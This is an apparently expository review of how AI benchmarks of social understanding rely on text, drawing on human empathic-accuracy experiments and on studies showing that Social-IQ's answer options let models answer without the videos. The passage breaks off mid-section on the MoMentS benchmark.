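# Extending text-based tests of social understanding to tone of voice, facial expression and timing

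## Why tests of social understanding use text, and what a transcript leaves out

Social cognition is perceiving, interpreting and predicting other people's feelings, thoughts, intentions and relationships. Psychologists have long tested it in children and adults, and AI researchers now give similar tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these tests use only written text, as *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) calls tests that combine several kinds of input "rare". But people mostly deal with each other by voice or face to face, where words are only part of what they communicate.

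Someone who has just received a set of slides from a colleague says, "Great, thanks for that." A transcript contains the same four words whether the line is thanks or something closer to a complaint. It is thanks if it comes at once, in a warm voice, with a glance up and a smile. If the speaker says it in a flat voice after two seconds of silence, still staring at the screen, it is closer to a complaint, and the colleague will start to wonder what is wrong with the slides.

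The transcript also keeps the order of speakers and what they said earlier, which can help a lot. If an earlier line shows that the slides came a day late, most readers will guess the tone. The transcript leaves out nonverbal cues, meaning anything other than the words that carries social information: facial expression, gaze, gesture, posture and prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pausing of speech). A transcriber who adds "(sarcastically)" restores some of this information, but only by deciding what the speaker meant.

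When people explain how they interpret a social interaction, they cite things a transcript leaves out. Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SOCIAL GENOME*, asked annotators to watch 272 one-minute videos of face-to-face interactions, answer questions about them and write out their reasoning. Of the 5,777 reasoning steps they wrote, 44% referred to something visible, 27% to the words and 17% to the voice. But a person may mention a frown even when the words alone were enough to answer the question, so experiments that withhold the words, the sound or the picture in turn are a better guide to what people need.

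### The written tests and how models score on them

The best-known kind of item is the false-belief story. It tests theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others to explain or predict their behaviour. In a classic version, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, often passed such items but failed when Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible. Newer models do much better on plain false-belief stories. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put close to 100% probability on the container that matched the character's outdated belief and none on the one that held the object,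 while the older GPT-4o was erratic.

Models are also starting to score highly on broader collections of tests. ToMBench has eight tasks and 2,860 items, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *ZenGen*, the ZenGen Team (2026) took the best score that any of its models reached on each part of ToMBench, and the median of those scores was 90.6%.

Some false-belief questions nest several beliefs, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that many such questions are easier than they look. If all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event is enough to answer the question. In Hi-ToM, an older test, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions needed a separate event for each layer. In 85% of them, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question or the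 object's actual location.

You et al. then wrote stories in which every layer depends on its own event. When the models answered directly, GPT-6 Sol got 92% right with one layer and 32.5% with four, and the average over four models fell from 73.5% to 20%. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-6 Sol still got only 42% right on the four-layer questions in narrative form. But people, who could not reread the stories, got only about 9% right at four and five layers, so the models' low scores do not show that they lack an ability people have.

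Social commonsense questions are about why people act as they do, how they will feel and what they will do next. The standard set of these questions is SocialIQA, from 2019. A typical question about motive is "Why did Emily prepare meticulously for her speech at an esteemed conference?", which comes from a similar test called MotiveBench and is quoted in *Pigeonholing* (2026). Mathur and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models answered most SocialIQA questions correctly but still did worse than people, though the studies they cite for this are from 2022 and 2024.

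More recent figures come from the *ZenGen* team's own test, which covers mental states, social interaction and norms. Twenty models, some of them small, averaged 94% on items with one right option, 56% on items with several, and 63% on open-ended questions. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 72%. These lower scores make the models look worse than they are, because the team deliberately kept rewritten items that models got wrong and counted an item with several right options as correct only if the model got the whole set. With four options, a model with an independent 86% chance of judging each one correctly would get all four right only about 55% of the time.

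Psychologists developed tests of emotional intelligence to measure how well people understand and manage emotions. In one item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies, many of whom were students. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), the leading models of the time also beat people on the test that includes the Alfonso item and on Strange Stories, which are about characters who say things they do not literally mean.

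Scores fall again on harder written tests. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025, and none identified more than 38% of the hidden emotions in English. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying how to improve it, and the junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior colleague felt aggrieved, but the official answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. The text doesn't indicate the tone of voice, and it is easy to imagine one in which the models would have been right.

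In a simulated dialogue, the model plays one character, usually opposite another model, and a separate model rates the conversation. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Maya, who asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Only Maya knows whether she can attend. Leo should look over a slide if she can and present in her place if she can't. An immediate offer to take over sounds kind, but it is the wrong response if Maya can attend.

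GPT-6 Astra averaged 9.75 out of 10 for achieving its goals in such conversations. Kang and colleagues also had both characters write down separately what they had agreed, then checked whether the plan fitted the hidden facts and the conversation supported it. Astra passed on 81% of tasks. Across thirteen models, 36% of the conversations with a goal rating of 8 or more failed this check. The partner was always a small, weak model, and a mismatch between the two written records counts as a failure, so the partner was partly responsible for some failures, but the goal rating should have reflected those too.

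### Why text came first

The most obvious reason these tests use text is that early language models could take in only text. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) dates the text-only stage of psychological assessment with such models to 2020 to 2022. Multimodal models, which also accept images, sound or video, appear from 2023. Several of the standard written tests already existed by then.

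Written items also take very little work to produce. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five of their tests, aiming to use a single prompt for each. It produced 105 new scenarios, and when 467 people took an old and a new version of one of the tests, the two were equally difficult. Chen and colleagues had more trouble with pictures. A model wrote the stories for their test without much difficulty, but they had to fix about 567 of the 844 illustrations. Some showed the same child twice in one scene or gave a child a third arm. In another, a mother apologised for not buying the right toy while the toy was in plain view, which ruined the question about what the child believed.

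Changing a written item takes seconds. In Ullman's transparent bag example, a small edit reverses the right answer and leaves the rest of the story unchanged. Making the same change to a film clip requires reshooting the scene, and the actors may also change their pace or expression. Scoring is also easy, at least for multiple choice, where a program compares the chosen letter with the key.

A less obvious advantage of text is that a story can contain its own answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' stories, Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then shouts after her that he wants a blue robot instead. The narrator adds that the shop was noisy and that she did not hear. The answer to "What does she think he wants?" is indisputably "the race car", because the narrator has said what she heard. A recording of a real mother in a shop has no narrator. She might have half heard him, or heard and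 pretended not to, and whoever writes the answer key has to find out or guess.

Recordings also raise practical problems. The people in them have to consent, perhaps to uses that nobody has thought of yet. Clips from films and television belong to someone else, so researchers may be able to analyse them but not share them. Recordings are also harder to anonymise. Changing the names and a few details is usually enough for a transcript, but faces and voices identify people. Blurring a face hides its expression and disguising a voice changes its prosody, so the usual remedies destroy the evidence. Liu, Rabbani and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Gaze of LLMs*, reviewed 176 papers on systems that interpret human behaviour from sound or pictures. They found that discussions of ethics centred on legal and rights-related risks such as privacy, and that 45% of the papers did not mention ethics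 or risks.

### Five ways to put the missing information back

The easiest way to include tone of voice or facial expression in a text-based test is to describe it in words, such as "she said coldly" or "he looked away". Any language model can read these descriptions, and the test writer controls exactly what information the model gets. But "coldly" is already an interpretation. Someone heard a certain pitch and a certain pause and concluded that the speaker was cold, and the model gets only the conclusion. Mathur and colleagues had their annotators separate observations, such as "mouth wide open", from interpretations, such as "surprised". A description that gives only observations leaves the model some interpreting to do. Even then, the describer has picked out the mouth from everything else in the scene, and picking out what matters is a good part of social understanding.

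Many working systems also convert audio and video to text internally, so the problem extends beyond test design. In the review by Liu and colleagues, 109 of the 176 systems took in video and 89 took in audio. The central language model received text in 171 of them, and only text in 77. In those 77, other software had first turned any audio or video into transcripts or captions, losing much of the prosody and timing. The review covers work up to August 2025, and models that take sound directly have become more common since.

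A still picture preserves facial expression, posture, gaze direction and where people are standing. It loses movement, voice and timing, and someone has to choose which moment to show. A picture adds something only when the question depends on it. Chen and colleagues tested models on stories whose text contained all the necessary information, with and without illustrations, and counted a story as correct only if the model answered every question about it correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.2% without the pictures and 92.5% with them. On a different set, where some answers depended on the picture, it scored 62.5%, compared with 52% for people. The pictures in these tests are storybook illustrations that often show who can see which object, which is very different from reading a half-suppressed smile.

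An audio recording keeps the words and adds prosody, hesitations, sighs and the gap before a reply. Testing with audio requires an audio-language model, which takes in speech directly, because a system that runs speech recognition first works only from a transcript. Recordings still leave out faces and gestures, such as a silent nod. Because they include the words, a model may also score well by relying mostly on them.

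Video with sound comes closest to what a bystander sees and hears. A model may not receive all of it, since many systems sample a limited number of frames, and a quick glance can fall between two of them. A bystander also only observes the interaction, which limits what a test can measure. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) criticizes Social-IQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about YouTube clips, for not showing whether a model can respond helpfully, control its own tone or adapt over time.

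A live exchange tests when a system chooses to speak as well as what it says. A full-duplex system, which can listen and speak at the same time, can also murmur agreement or interrupt. But live tests are hard to repeat because the other person reacts to what the system does, so no two systems face the same conversation. A slow network connection can also be mistaken for a socially awkward pause. Researchers could avoid these problems by using written tests if the scores predicted conduct in live conversation, but they would first need to show that the scores do.

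### How to tell what a test measures

Each of these formats adds a channel, meaning one stream of information such as the transcript, the sound or the picture. Adding a channel to a test does not guarantee that the test measures the use of it. Imagine 200 recordings of "Great, thanks for that", half sincere and half sarcastic, each with the conversation leading up to it. Guessing gets 50%. Now give a model only the transcripts. Its score is the text-only baseline, and suppose it comes to 75%. That is what one would expect if the earlier conversation gave the answer away in half the cases and the model guessed the rest:

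0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

If the same model gets 80% with the sound on, the sound has added 5 points out of a possible 25. Reporting 80% as a score for hearing tone of voice would therefore be misleading.

Researchers can also use channel ablation, in which they remove or alter one channel, for instance by muting the clip or replacing the voice with a flat synthetic one, and measure how much the score drops. A small drop may mean that the model doesn't use the voice, or that the face conveys the same information, so removing either one barely lowers the score. A large drop is also ambiguous, since the model may do worse on a clip with a robotic voice simply because its training data included nothing similar.

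A shortcut is a regularity in a test that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. For example, the answer to some Hi-ToM questions was the object's true location. Recordings have shortcuts too. If all the sarcastic clips came from comedies, a model could learn to identify sarcasm by the sound of a studio audience.

A benchmark's reference label is the answer scored as correct, and for social questions it can come from several sources. Schlegel and colleagues' tests take theirs from experts and from theories of emotion. Many other tests use the consensus of independent observers and report how far they agreed, often as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. But observers can all be wrong, as when ten people agree that a speaker's thanks were sincere although the speaker was furious.

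An objective criterion avoids this by basing the label on a fact about the world, such as whether two people in a recording had met before. Such facts are not always available. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) uses clips from narrative video games, which record events unusually well, yet only 56% of its 532 labels can be checked against the game's own display or its chart of the plot. The rest come from the script and its branches, and many concern intentions, future behaviour and empathy. Objective criteria are therefore easiest to find for relationships and events and hardest for feelings, where tone and expression presumably matter most.

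Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after, and a test can lack it even if its answer key is perfect. Schlegel and colleagues used two written parts of a four-part test battery and left out the part that measures recognition of emotion from nonverbal cues. This was reasonable, since they wanted to know whether models reason correctly about emotions. But the results are about "emotional intelligence", which a reader could easily take to include noticing that someone is upset. People who reason well about emotions are probably also somewhat better at noticing them, so a written test can stand in for a test of both. A model that learned about emotions from text could have one ability without the other, and a written score of 81% doesn't show whether it has both.

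## The empathic accuracy experiments on words, voice and sight

Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments that give some groups a full recording and others only some of its channels, such as the words or the sound. Many of these experiments measure empathic accuracy, which is how closely someone's guess about another person's thoughts and feelings matches what that person reports.

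### How the experiments work

William Ickes and colleagues developed the standard method in 1990. In *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) used it to compare channels. They filmed pairs of students arguing for eight minutes about the most influential films of the past ten years. Whoever got more of their own choices onto the pair's final list won $2. Afterwards one student from each pair watched the video, stopped it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote down what it was. Typical entries were "Stop going so fast" and "beaten".

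The researchers chose 16 of these moments from six students, eight mostly thoughts and eight mostly feelings. They cut a clip for each one, 28 seconds long on average, ending just after the thought or feeling occurred. Then 197 other students wrote down what they believed the person was thinking or feeling at that point. Depending on their group, they got the full video, the sound alone, the silent video or a transcript of what both people said.

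Two coders compared every guess with the original report and scored it from 0 to 2 points. One of the filmed students had written "BORED!" An observer who answered "calm, just listening; no emotion" got 1 point, and one who mentioned boredom got 2.

The observers were not very good at this, averaging 6.87 points out of a possible 32, but they did pick up something about the particular person and moment. When Hall and Schmid Mast shuffled the answers of 17 observers, so that the coders compared each answer with the wrong clip, the average was only 1.89.

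### How much the words, the voice and the picture contributed

Hall and Schmid Mast also varied the question. They asked some observers for thoughts, some for feelings and some for both, which is the standard instruction. The average scores out of 32 were:

| What observers received | Asked for thoughts and feelings | Asked for thoughts | Asked for feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full video with sound | 9.06 | 7.29 | 9.00 |
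| Sound only | 8.86 | 7.11 | 7.94 |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 6.41 | 6.38 |
| Silent video | 4.15 | 4.70 | 5.38 |

Under the standard instruction, the transcript took observers a little over half of the way from the shuffled score to the full-video score:

(6.12 − 1.89) ÷ (9.06 − 1.89) = 0.59

The same calculation gives 97% for the sound and 32% for the silent video. These percentages are rough, since the groups had only 13 to 24 people each.

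Hall and Schmid Mast concluded that words contributed most to accuracy, followed by the voice and then the picture. Their main evidence for the importance of words is that the three groups who had them did much better than the group who watched the silent video (effect size r = .51). But two of those three groups also heard the voice, and the group who had only the transcript did not do significantly better than the silent-video group. Adding the voice to the words raised scores by a significant 2.74 points, and adding the picture raised them by only another 0.20.

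Sound may help partly for reasons other than tone. Hodges and Kezer (2021) point out in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* that reading a transcript takes more mental effort than listening. A recording also preserves timing.

In an earlier experiment, from 1999, Gesn and Ickes gave one group the full video, another the sound alone, and a third the video with its sound electronically filtered so that people could hear the tone but not the words. No group was given a transcript. The first two groups did about equally well and the third did much worse, though still better than chance. Hall and Schmid Mast note that filtering distorts the voice and makes it frustrating to listen to, so the missing words may not explain the whole drop.

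The advantage of having the words depended on the question, shrinking from r = .51 to r = .33 when Hall and Schmid Mast asked only about feelings. They also checked whether the clips that were easy on full video were easy in the other formats. For observers asked only about thoughts, a clip's difficulty on full video was unrelated to its difficulty on silent video (r = −.06), while for those asked only about feelings the correlation was .47. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 16 clips, but the pattern suggests that people paid more attention to faces and bodies when the question was about feelings.

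All these scores might favour words, because the coders compared a written guess with a written report. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, avoided written answers. They filmed people talking about four good and four bad events in their lives. Within half an hour, the speakers watched their videos and moved a slider between 1 (very negative) and 9 (very positive) to show how they had felt at each moment. Observers used the same slider to show how they thought the speaker felt. The score was the correlation between the two sets of ratings, averaged over five-second periods. It is close to 1 if the observer's slider rises and falls with the speaker's and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

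Each of the 93 observers rated 20 of the 40 videos. The average correlation was .47 for those with picture and sound, .31 for those with sound only and .21 for those with the silent picture. Observers were therefore more accurate with sound alone than with picture alone, even when nobody had to put anything into words. There was no transcript group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the tone of voice. The picture-and-sound group also came from an earlier study by the same researchers, which makes the difference between .31 and .47 somewhat less certain.

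In the two earlier experiments, people who heard the sound recordings, which include tone of voice, did about as well as people who saw the full video. People who read the transcript, which is what a written benchmark gives a model, did significantly worse than those who saw the video. Zaki and colleagues describe the experiments as finding that verbal information alone worked about as well as words and picture together, but this is true only of the sound recordings.

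How much the picture helped also depended on the speaker and the topic. When observers had only the silent picture, speakers who described themselves as emotionally expressive were easier to read than others while talking about bad events, but not while talking about good ones. This is probably because most people smile when they talk about something pleasant, and many smile out of politeness, so a smile reveals less than a frown. The study had only 11 speakers, but the result is a reason to be cautious about building a test from a few actors with expressive faces.

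### Whether seeing the speaker helps people who can already hear

Later experiments did not reproduce the large gain that Zaki and colleagues found when they added the picture to the sound. Jospe, Genzer and colleagues (2020), in *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues to physiological synchrony*, used a similar method with 28 speakers and 72 observers. Observers were more accurate with the sound, but adding the picture did not help. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Differential impacts of audiovisual information on empathic accuracy in people with schizophrenia*, found no significant difference between sound alone and sound with picture among their 50 healthy participants. But they used only two clips per condition, so one unusually hard clip could have hidden a real benefit.

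Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, went further and argued that seeing a speaker can make people worse at judging emotions. Across five experiments, with roughly 200 to 600 people in each, those who could only hear a speaker were generally more accurate than those who could also see them. Two of the experiments used live conversations between strangers. In one, pairs talked in a lit room and in a dark one while a night-vision camera filmed them. Coders who watched the films rated people as slightly less expressive in the dark, so greater expressiveness does not explain the voice-only advantage. One explanation Kraus offers, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Listening is underrated*, is that people are good at hiding their emotions with their faces.

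However, the advantage is small and depends on the scoring. Kraus also scored the experiments by correlating each person's guesses across several emotions with the other person's own ratings. On this measure, voice-only scored higher in all five experiments but significantly so in only two, by between 0.10 and 0.35 standard deviations. *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), a critic's reanalysis of the data, concluded that the advantage was too slight to matter in practice.

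A "voice-only" recording contains everything the speaker said, so Kraus's result is not evidence against the importance of words. The results differ on whether seeing the speaker helps people who can already hear. It helped in one experiment, made no clear difference in several and slightly reduced accuracy in Kraus's. On this evidence, its average benefit is probably small when people are talking about their lives or arguing about films. For other kinds of question it can be much larger.

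### What Mehrabian tested, and the "7-38-55" rule

The popular rule that 7% of a message's meaning comes from the words, 38% from the voice and 55% from the face is based on two experiments that Albert Mehrabian and colleagues published in 1967. If the rule were true, written tests of social understanding would leave out nearly all of that meaning.

In the first experiment, people listened to single words, often in a tone that conflicted with the meaning, and judged the speaker's attitude. Tone influenced them more than the word did. In the second, people heard the word "maybe" in a positive, neutral or negative tone while looking at a photograph of a positive, neutral or negative face. The face influenced them more than the tone. Mehrabian combined the two results into a weighted sum:

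judged attitude = 0.07 × words + 0.38 × voice + 0.55 × face

Lapakko (2007), in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*, explains why this does not support the rule. Neither experiment compared all three channels at once. The participants in the second were 37 female psychology students, and the word "maybe" gave them almost no information. Mehrabian also meant the result to apply only to feelings and attitudes, and called the general version absurd. For example, a person who is told which drawer an eraser is in does not get 93% of that information from the speaker's face and voice.

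The experiments also did not measure accuracy. Mehrabian's team paired every tone with every expression, so there was no real attitude for the listeners to get right. The results show which channel swayed people's judgements, but people may well trust a face more than they should. Noller (1985) cites research in which people's reliance on what they saw varied with the emotion they were judging and how much the channels disagreed.

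The rule has remained popular despite all this. Of 79 websites that repeated the figures, Lapakko found four that questioned them. According to one of the others, people writing emails have only 7% of the usual resources. But Hall and Schmid Mast's transcript readers, who were in much the same position as someone reading an email, got 59% of the way to the full-video score.

### Short clips and questions with factual answers

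Some researchers score people's judgements against facts instead of self-reports. In 1992 Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal published a meta-analysis of studies in which people judged others from "thin slices", observations lasting less than five minutes and often less than 30 seconds. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these judgements predicted objective outcomes with an average correlation of about .39.

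If the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" for half of the clips and observers say "yes" half of the time, a correlation of .39 means that they are right in (1 + 0.39) ÷ 2, or about 70%, of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer observation added little across the studies, although later work that varied clip length within one experiment found modest gains. Benchmark clips of 20 or 30 seconds are therefore not obviously too short. However, the average correlation covers many kinds of judgement and does not show whether observers relied on words, voices or faces.

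The Interpersonal Perception Task, which Costanzo and Archer published in 1989, also uses an objective criterion. Viewers watch short, unscripted clips and answer questions such as whether two people are strangers, friends or relatives.

Nonverbal cues contribute more to accuracy than words do on this test and on an older test with factual answers, the Situational Interpretations Test. The empathic accuracy experiments found the opposite. Archer and Akert, who made the older test, gave some people only a typed transcript and concluded in 1977 that the words did not contribute to accuracy at all. Zaki and colleagues cite one study of this kind in which the picture was more useful than the sound and another in which the two were about equally useful.

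Hall and Schmid Mast suggest that people look to the words first and turn to nonverbal cues mainly when the words are uninformative or conflict with those cues. The scenes in the Interpersonal Perception Task were chosen so that nobody says anything that gives away the answer, so people who read only the transcript are bound to do badly. The task is therefore a good test of whether someone can use nonverbal cues, but it doesn't show how often people need them in daily life. FriendBench takes the same approach with clips in which people and AI models judge whether two people had met before. People who read only the transcripts did no better than chance.

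The empathic accuracy experiments have the opposite bias if the people in them tend to say what is on their minds. Hodges and Kezer call thoughts that people voice in this way transparent, and observers guess them more accurately. A benchmark's designers could make the text-only baseline almost as high or as low as they liked by choosing more or fewer moments with transparent thoughts.

### Using self-reports as an answer key

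People are a better source on their own feelings than bystanders are, but they don't always know what they felt. Someone watching a video of themselves may remember a feeling or may infer it from what they see and hear. Hall and Schmid Mast told their students to report only what they distinctly remembered from the conversation. They still could not rule out that hearing their own words again had influenced the students' reports, which would have favored observers who also had the words. Zaki and colleagues' slider does not solve this problem, because their speakers also listened to themselves before rating how they had felt. One way to check would be to have half of the speakers report with the sound off.

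A correct guess may also have little to do with the person in the clip. Hodges and Kezer asked 326 White American students to guess the thoughts of nine men from the Middle East during filmed interviews. They expected students who relied on stereotypes to do worse, but those students did better. In an earlier study, observers who assumed that new mothers were tired and loved their babies also did better than those who assumed less. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about new mothers, so it could use the same shortcut. A benchmark's designers could measure how well a model scores from general knowledge about people by giving it one sentence about the situation and no transcript.

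An older objection to how researchers score these guesses goes back to Lee Cronbach in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*. Two people who both tick the middle of every scale will appear to understand each other perfectly, even if neither has thought about the other. Correlations avoid this problem, since a slider that never moves cannot correlate with another person's ratings. But they ignore constant errors. If a speaker's ratings are 4, 5 and 6 and the observer's are 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1, although the observer thinks that someone in a fairly neutral mood is happy. A model could therefore score highly for following changes in emotion while being wrong throughout about how the person feels.

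### What carries over to AI benchmarks

The human results suggest that, on a benchmark built on ordinary conversation, a model given only the transcript should do fairly well on questions about thoughts and feelings, and that adding sound should help more than adding pictures. The transcript could be nearly useless for questions about relationships. Psychology has no general figure for how much each channel contributes that benchmark designers could use.

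The experiments measure how much people learn from each channel, and a model's results could differ even on the same clips. A model might learn more from a transcript than a student who reads it once, and less from a sigh. Testing people on the same clips, with the same channels removed, helps show whether a model that gains little from the sound is missing something people can hear.

Average scores can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. Zaki and colleagues suggest that their speakers' words and tone mostly conveyed the same thing. But when someone says "Great, thanks for that" in a flat voice, the tone reverses the meaning. If one clip in twenty contained such a reversal, a model that ignored tone would misread every sarcastic remark but score at most five percentage points lower than a model that heard everything.

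## Social-IQ and video questions that can be answered without the video

Removing the sound or picture from a video test shows how much a model relies on them, but only if the model needs the recording to answer the questions. On Social-IQ, the best-known video test of social understanding, a small language model learned to pick the right answers without the recording or even the questions.

### The two versions of Social-IQ

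For *Social-IQ*, Zadeh, Chan and colleagues (2019) collected 1,250 YouTube videos of people interacting and hired undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University to write six questions about each. A typical question is "Why does the woman pretend to not hear the man?", and the answer is that he hurt her feelings. The team rejected questions such as "Is the man lifting weights?", which anyone can answer by looking. Every question came with four right answers and three wrong ones. In the main form of the test, a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, so guessing gives 50%. People scored 95.08% and the best model 64.82%.

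To prevent shortcuts, Zadeh and colleagues trained the students and had other annotators check the questions and answers. Right and wrong answers also had the same spread of lengths, so a model could not do well by always choosing the longer one. According to the team, every question required information from more than one channel.

*Social-IQ 2.0 Challenge @ ICCV 2023* (2023), a competition page from CMU MultiComp Lab, presents a second version of the test. It has over 1,000 one-minute videos, including film scenes and conversations in cars, and more than 6,000 questions. Each question has one right option and three wrong ones, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Nearly half of the videos overlap with the first version, but almost all the questions are new. Researchers download the videos from YouTube, so the test shrinks whenever someone deletes one.

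### Answering from the options alone

Guo, Li and Haffari (2023), in *DeSIQ*, measured how well a model could pick the right answer from the answer options alone. They trained T5-small, a small text-only language model, on options labelled right or wrong, then tested it on options from other videos. The model never received a question, transcript or video. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, but the model scored 100% on the first version of Social-IQ and 63.35% on the second.

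The second score is what one would expect if the options revealed the answer to about 51% of the questions and the model guessed the rest:

0.51 + (0.49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.63

The most likely cause is the way people write wrong answers. Someone who has just watched a video can write the right answer by describing what happened, but has to invent the wrong ones, which may be vaguer, blunter or more negative as a result. Guo and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the options from the first version, and the right and wrong ones formed two clearly separate groups, but they did not identify the wording responsible.

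The perfect score is itself suspicious. The first version's test questions had more than 5,000 options in total, and some of the wrong ones must have read like right ones. Habits of phrasing alone seem unlikely to separate them without a single mistake, so the data files may have contained another difference that the audit did not find. Guo and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. The 63% is probably a better guide to how much the wording of such options reveals the answer.

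### What the option swaps show

To find out what T5-small had learned, Guo and colleagues kept the trained model and changed the options in the test questions. They replaced either the right option or the wrong ones with answers to other questions. With four options, the scores were:

| Change to the options | Social-IQ | Social-IQ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 63.35% |
| Wrong options replaced by wrong answers to other questions | 99.97% | 59.66% |
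| Right option replaced by a right answer to another question | 100% | 62.36% |
| Wrong options replaced by right answers to other questions | 25.03% | 24.72% |
| Right option replaced by a wrong answer to another question | 23.76% | 23.72% |

Replacing each question's wrong answers with other wrong answers made little difference, so the model had not depended on the original ones.

The most revealing change is to replace the right option with the right answer to a different question. Suppose the question is why the woman pretends not to hear the man, and the right option is now "by hugging for a long time", the answer to a question about how two men showed their forgiveness. None of the options answers the question any more, so no model should favour the replacement. T5-small still chose such replacements as often as it had chosen the real answers, because it had learned what right answers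 generally look like.

The score fell to chance when every option was a right answer to some question, or when every option was wrong. This confirms that the model had been relying only on the difference between right-looking and wrong-looking options. The drop is not a failing of the model, because nobody can tell which of four right answers belongs to a question they have not seen.

### The repair and what it leaves open

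Guo and colleagues repaired the test by replacing every wrong option, in both the training and test data, with a right answer to another question. All four options now read like right answers, so a model can't reliably choose the correct one just by looking for an option that does. When they retrained T5-small on the repaired options from Social-IQ 2.0, it scored 28.07%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

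A right answer to one question often makes no sense as an option for another. The first version of Social-IQ includes the question "Why does the blonde man seem sad?" If one of the options is an answer to a different question that begins "no, he is being sarcastic", a model can reject it without knowing anything about the man, because "no" does not answer a "why" question. About a third of Social-IQ's questions begin with "why", a quarter with "how" and nearly a fifth with "is" or "does", so swapping answers between questions at random produces many such mismatches.

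The scores support this. T5-small got 57.23% on the repaired Social-IQ 2.0 when given the question and the options together, still without any video. By the same arithmetic as before, about 43% of the answers could be inferred from the text.

Guo and colleagues also tried taking the wrong options from other questions about the same video, so that they would mention the same people. On the first version, this made the test harder for T5-small when it read the question and chose between two options. It scored 63.08%, compared with 73.47% when the wrong option came from another video. With four options, it scored about 62% either way. *Social IQa* (2019), a written test of social commonsense, had already used a more careful form of this idea. Its writers supplied right answers to different but related questions as wrong options, which should be harder to dismiss on grammar or topic. But the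 more closely a wrong option fits the question, the greater the risk that it is also true. For example, "She is tired" might explain both why a woman is quiet and why she left early.

On the repaired test, adding the video raised T5-small's score from 57.23% to 68.93%, and adding the sound instead raised it to 74.13%. Adding the transcript lowered it to 52.02%, and adding all three lowered it to 37.72%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to the transcripts' length. Because the model did worse when given more evidence, these scores are weak evidence of how useful each channel is.

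### Larger models take the same shortcut

T5-small is a text model with video features attached, and a model designed for video might have made better use of the recordings. In *VEGAS*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained one, Video-LLaVA, on the original Social-IQ 2.0. It scored 69.57% when given only the answer options and 77.77% when given the question as well. With the video added it scored 77.34%, and with both the video and subtitles, 79.17%. The video and subtitles together therefore added only 1.4 points to the score from the question and options, so the 79.17% figure alone could overstate how well the model understood the videos.

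Li and colleagues then built a model that selects frames relevant to the question instead of evenly spaced ones, and gave it extra training on emotions and social scenes. It scored 66.23% without the video, 75.51% with it, and 80.90% with both video and subtitles. That last score is nearly the same as Video-LLaVA's, but this model gained 9.28 points from the video.

This is progress in building models, but it does not fix the test, because another model can still score 77.77% from the text of the questions. A benchmark's baseline should therefore be the highest score any model reaches without the recording, since a low score from one model may only mean that it did not learn the shortcut.

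Another way to deal with leaky options is to remove them. Li and colleagues asked models to answer in their own words and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer matched the right option. A Video-LLaVA without the special training scored 42.2% from the video alone and 49.5% with subtitles. The dialogue therefore added 7.3 points, compared with 1.8 in the multiple-choice test. The comparison is loose because the training differed, but it suggests that the options had hidden how much the dialogue helped. *Social Caption* (2026) also scores models' descriptions of interactions. The drawback of free answers is that a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether they are right.

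### MoMentS and the checking of wrong options during writing

Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *MoMentS*, tried from the start to prevent models from answering without the video. Their 2,344 questions cover beliefs, intentions, emotions and other mental states in 168 short films. In a first trial, online workers wrote both the questions and the wrong options, and models got more than half right without the films. The researchers then rewrote wrong options themselves, but this did not solve the problem.

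They then built a language model into the writing software. Whenever an annotator proposed three wrong options, the model tried to answer the question six times without the film, with the options in a new order each time. If it was right at least five times, the software flagged the options as biased. This rule is lenient, because options that led the model to the right answer four times out of six would pass, although guessing would average only 1.5 right answers.

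The check still helped a great deal. Villa-Cueva and colleagues gave four models the questions and options from MoMentS and from Social-IQ 2.0 without any recordings. They also tested the models on MoMentS with the transcript of the relevant scene, and with the transcript and still frames:

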